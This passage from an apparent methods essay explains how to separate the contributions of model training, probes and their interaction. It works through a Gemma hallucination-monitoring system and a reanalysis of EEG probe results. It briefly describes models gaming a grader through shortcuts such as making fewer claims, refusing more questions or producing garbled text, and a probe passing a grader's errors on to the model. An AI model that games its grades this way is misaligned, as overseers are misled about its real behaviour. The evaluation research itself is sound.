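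A very different matrix can produce the same averages, so the averaged shares alone don't show whether the developer needs a new probe. Suppose the base probe scored 0.935 on the fine-tuned model and the joint probe scored 0.765 on the base model, with the two matched scores still at 0.80 and 0.90. The interaction would be zero, and the shares would again be 0.135 and −0.035. The developer should then keep the old probe, because it beats the joint probe on the new model. In the low-transfer result, the old probe scores only 0.79 on the new model, so the developer needs a new one.

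It's therefore better to report the interaction separately. The low-transfer gain of 0.10 is the sum of −0.01 from the model, −0.18 from the probe and 0.29 from the interaction.

A refitted probe allows another split, with the model held fixed. Suppose a refitted probe scores 0.89 on the low-transfer model. Replacing the base probe with the refitted one then adds 0.10, and replacing the refitted probe with the joint one adds only 0.01. Anyone with labels could get nearly all of this benefit by refitting a probe, without the joint probe's weights.

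### Easier to read, better behaved, or better monitored

Papers on probes and training use "improvement" for at least three different things. The probed property may be easier to read from the model's activations, the model may behave better by itself, or the model and probe together may behave better.

A matrix of probe scores measures only how easily a probe can read the property. Every cell is a probe's score on fixed texts, so the matrix doesn't show what either model would write. A model can represent falsehood more clearly and still invent as many dates as before. For example, with a strong KL penalty, Obeso and colleagues' detectors kept most of their AUROC gain while the model's text hardly changed.

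To show that the model behaves better, researchers need to run both models on the same prompts with no probe attached and have the answers graded by a grader that played no part in training. They also need to check that the model did not improve its grade through shortcuts, such as making fewer claims, refusing more questions or writing text too garbled to be marked wrong. Better behaviour can even make a property look harder to read. If the obvious errors disappear first, a probe tested on the model's own answers has to detect the subtle ones that remain.

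The whole system also includes what happens when the probe fires, such as warning the user, blocking the answer or asking the model to reconsider. Adding a filter may improve such a system without any change to the model. A claim that training improved the system therefore needs a comparison with the base model running in the same system, with the same probes, cutoff, prompts and number of attempts.

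### The breakdown of a 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations from a system that combines a trained Gemma model with probes that flag doubtful claims and reward probes that choose among 32 candidate corrections. They attribute 10 percentage points of that reduction to the trained model by itself, 35 to placing corrections in the text as the model writes, and 13 to the corrections themselves.

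The base model made 17.5 invented claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8 without corrections. When the system inserted corrections during writing, the number fell to 9.6, because the model wrote more cautiously once its own corrections appeared in the text. The corrections fixed or withdrew 3.1 of those claims but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones, which leaves a net count of 7.4.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the base model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, but used the first correction it wrote instead of the best of 32. They ran the trained model the same way, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives each step as a percentage of the base model's 17.5 invented claims, calculated from their counts over three seeds. Totals may differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

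| Source of the reduction | Base model, one correction | Trained model, one correction | Trained model, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model by itself | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Corrections placed in the text | 25.9 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Corrections themselves | 5.4 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Total | 31.3 | 56.6 | 58.0 |

More than half of the headline reduction can thus be achieved without changing any weights. The contribution from training again depends on whether it is counted before or after the monitor. Training alone removes 10% of the invented claims, but adding training to a system that already has the monitor increases the reduction by 25 percentage points. The published breakdown counts training first, so it attributes the smaller figure to the trained model.

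The interaction between training and monitoring is about 15 points, but it isn't evidence of co-adaptation, because reinforcement learning taught the model to respond to flagged claims and that skill is useful only when something flags them. Of the invented claims that the monitor caught, the model fixed or properly withdrew 21% before training and 56% after.

The monitor worked about equally well on both models. With corrections kept out of the text, it caught 62% of the invented claims in the base model's answers and 61% of those in the trained model's. This makes it unlikely that the system improved because the trained model was easier to monitor. The tests don't isolate how well the probes transfer, though, because both the text and the activations changed between them.

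The 25 points may overstate what training would add to a stronger system, such as one that already chooses the best of 32 candidate corrections. There is no result for the base model with corrections chosen this way and inserted into the text. But Prasad and colleagues did test both models with corrections kept out of the text, using either a single correction or the best of 32. Choosing the best of 32 raised the base model's success rate on caught claims from 17% to 31%, but the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. The weights contributed about 25 points to the overall reduction with a single correction and 21 with the best of 32. Training had apparently taught the model some of what selection by the reward probes could otherwise provide.

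The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the labelled corrections and retractions they had used to fit the reward probes, which helps separate the effect of the probe's reward from that of the labels. With the monitor, this version reached a reduction of 39.4%, about 8 points better than the base model, but without the monitor it invented about as many claims as before. This suggests that most of the 25 points required reinforcement learning and not just the labels. The evidence is limited because they tested only one seed and used about 350,000 examples for direct fine-tuning, compared with some 12 million sampled responses for reinforcement learning.

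The 10% reduction without the monitor is the best evidence that the model itself behaves better. The model wasn't simply making fewer claims, and its answers were about as good as before in other respects. In 999 blind comparisons, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final hallucinations. If it consistently mistakes some kind of true claim for a false one, the probe could learn that mistake and pass it to the model, and Gemini would then grade the result as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand for such problems.

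Training also made the model worse at standing by true claims, which the totals partly hide. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the base model stood by it 38% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This change happened because standing by a claim earned no reward.

The paper supports conclusions about how the model and the system behave, but none of these numbers shows that invented claims became easier to detect from Gemma's activations. Showing that would require probe scores for both models on the same texts.

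### An apparent model gain created by the probe

Researchers who compare probe scores can still credit the model with a gain that comes from how they set up the probes. A dispute about models that process electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, is an unusually detailed example. No probe took part in training these models, so co-adaptation can't be involved.

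In *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, Dani and Liebe (2026) trained the final block of two pretrained EEG models, BIOT and CBraMod, a little further on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset. They then fitted one linear probe to each frozen original and another to its adapted version. On CHB-MIT, a set of recordings from children with epilepsy, the AUROC for detecting seizures (where 100 is perfect) rose from 46.93 to 83.08 for BIOT and from 54.14 to 83.67 for CBraMod. They concluded that the frozen features fail to capture rare events like seizures and that adaptation is essential before clinical use.

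Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, ran the released code and their own implementation. They found that CBraMod's probe read a layer used in pretraining to reconstruct missing pieces of the signal, rather than the output of the encoder, the earlier part of the network that represents the recording. The code also left on dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero and is normally switched off outside training.

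The table gives their scores for the four combinations, averaged over five seeds. The adapted model starts from the pretrained weights in every row.

| What the probe reads | Dropout | Frozen CBraMod | Adapted CBraMod | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.36 | 74.04 | 8.67 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.29 | 85.35 | 2.06 |
| Encoder output | On | 87.12 | 87.53 | 0.40 |
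| Encoder output | Off | 92.00 | 92.02 | 0.01 |

Read properly, the frozen model scores 92.00, well above the 83.67 published for the adapted one. The information was in the encoder all along.

The reconstruction layer makes this information hard to read by shrinking it. About two-thirds of the variation in the encoder's output lies along directions that the layer reduces to less than 1% of the size of its strongest direction. A linear probe could undo this only with very large weights, which it won't reach in ten passes through the data. Dropout makes the task harder because it changes the activations more than twice as much as real differences between recordings do. The adaptation retrained the reconstruction layer along with the encoder's last block, so the probe had a better output to read. The apparent gain therefore came largely from the improved readout, even though both models had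 the same type of probe.

The released code also used pretrained weights for the frozen model but started the adaptation from random weights, unless the user set an option missing from all the supplied configuration files. This mismatch accounted for nearly all of BIOT's apparent gain. On the two patients in the test set, a probe on a randomly initialised BIOT scored 90.1, compared with 55.0 for the pretrained one, and adapting the random network added nothing. When the adaptation started from the pretrained weights, the gain was −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 2.6. When Johny and Sankoorikal tested five different groups of patients, random weights had no advantage on average, though the interval was very wide.

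Insufficient probe training can have a similar effect. On Siena, a second seizure dataset, BIOT seemed to gain 9.2 points from adaptation when every probe trained for ten passes at one learning rate. The researchers then searched the same 30 probe settings for the frozen and adapted models, with up to 500 passes. The frozen model's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the gain from adaptation shrank to 1.7. Two heavier adaptation recipes had apparent gains of 21.1 and 21.5 points, which fell to 2.4 and 3.1 after the same search. The search didn't change the encoders, so only the probes could have caused the difference.

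Results from a fixed recipe partly reflect how quickly the probe learns. If adaptation makes the activations larger along a useful direction, each update to the probe's weights changes its scores more, and the probe gets further in ten passes. A fully trained probe might score equally well on both models. Two results fit this explanation. Standardising the activations without any search also reduced the 9.2-point gain to 1.7. In a control, BIOT adapted to random noise instead of EEG still gained 7.6 points on Siena with the original recipe, although noise can't have taught the model anything about seizures.

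The reanalysis leaves open the possibility that adaptation helps. In 18 related comparisons with well-tuned probes, the estimated gains ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. The researchers ruled out effects larger than 3 points in either direction for 12 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. After seeing earlier results, they chose to read CBraMod's encoder output with dropout off, and they didn't test the two other datasets in the original paper. They couldn't verify which settings produced the published scores, and no configuration they tried reproduced all of those scores. They did establish that the released code can produce large gains on CHB-MIT without any improvement in the pretrained model.

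For language models, a matched comparison likewise requires more than using the same type of probe on both models. Both models should start from the same weights, the probes should read the same undistorted activations, and each probe should get an equally thorough search and enough training to converge. The swapped cells can expose some failures, such as a base probe that may have had too little training because the fine-tuned model's probe beats it on the base model. A swap wouldn't expose a damaged readout, because every probe moved to the base model would read the same damaged output.

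### Claims that each set of comparisons permits

The table starts with the two matched scores that most papers report. Each later row adds evidence to the comparisons above it.

| Comparisons | Claim they permit | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cells only | The new pair detects the property better than the old pair on these texts | Whether the model, the probe or the pairing improved |
| Refitted probe on the fine-tuned model, trained as thoroughly as the base probe | A new linear probe can read the property better, or no better, than before | Whether existing probes benefit |
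| Base probe on the fine-tuned model | The old probe gains, loses or keeps its score after the update | Whether the joint probe works on other models |
| Joint probe on the base model, completing the four cells | The model effect, probe effect and interaction have these sizes | What caused the interaction |
| Several joint runs, with swaps between seeds and a refit for each | The fit is shared between runs or specific to each one | Whether ordinary drift would do the same |
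| Several plain runs with the same labels and a similar amount of change | Training through the probe produced a private fit beyond ordinary drift, or no detectable one | Whether the result holds for other models, layers and properties |

No row supports a claim about behaviour. A claim that the model became more honest or accurate requires graded answers from both the base and fine-tuned models without the probe. A claim that training improved a monitored system also requires testing the base model in that system.

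An interaction near zero with a wide interval doesn't rule out co-adaptation between a probe and a model. Researchers can choose in advance the largest interaction they would consider negligible, then check whether the interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, Johny and Sankoorikal could call 12 of their 18 comparisons equivalent, but with a margin of 1 point, only two. A joint-training study with three or four seeds would probably face the same problem, and might be able to rule out a large private fit but not a small one.
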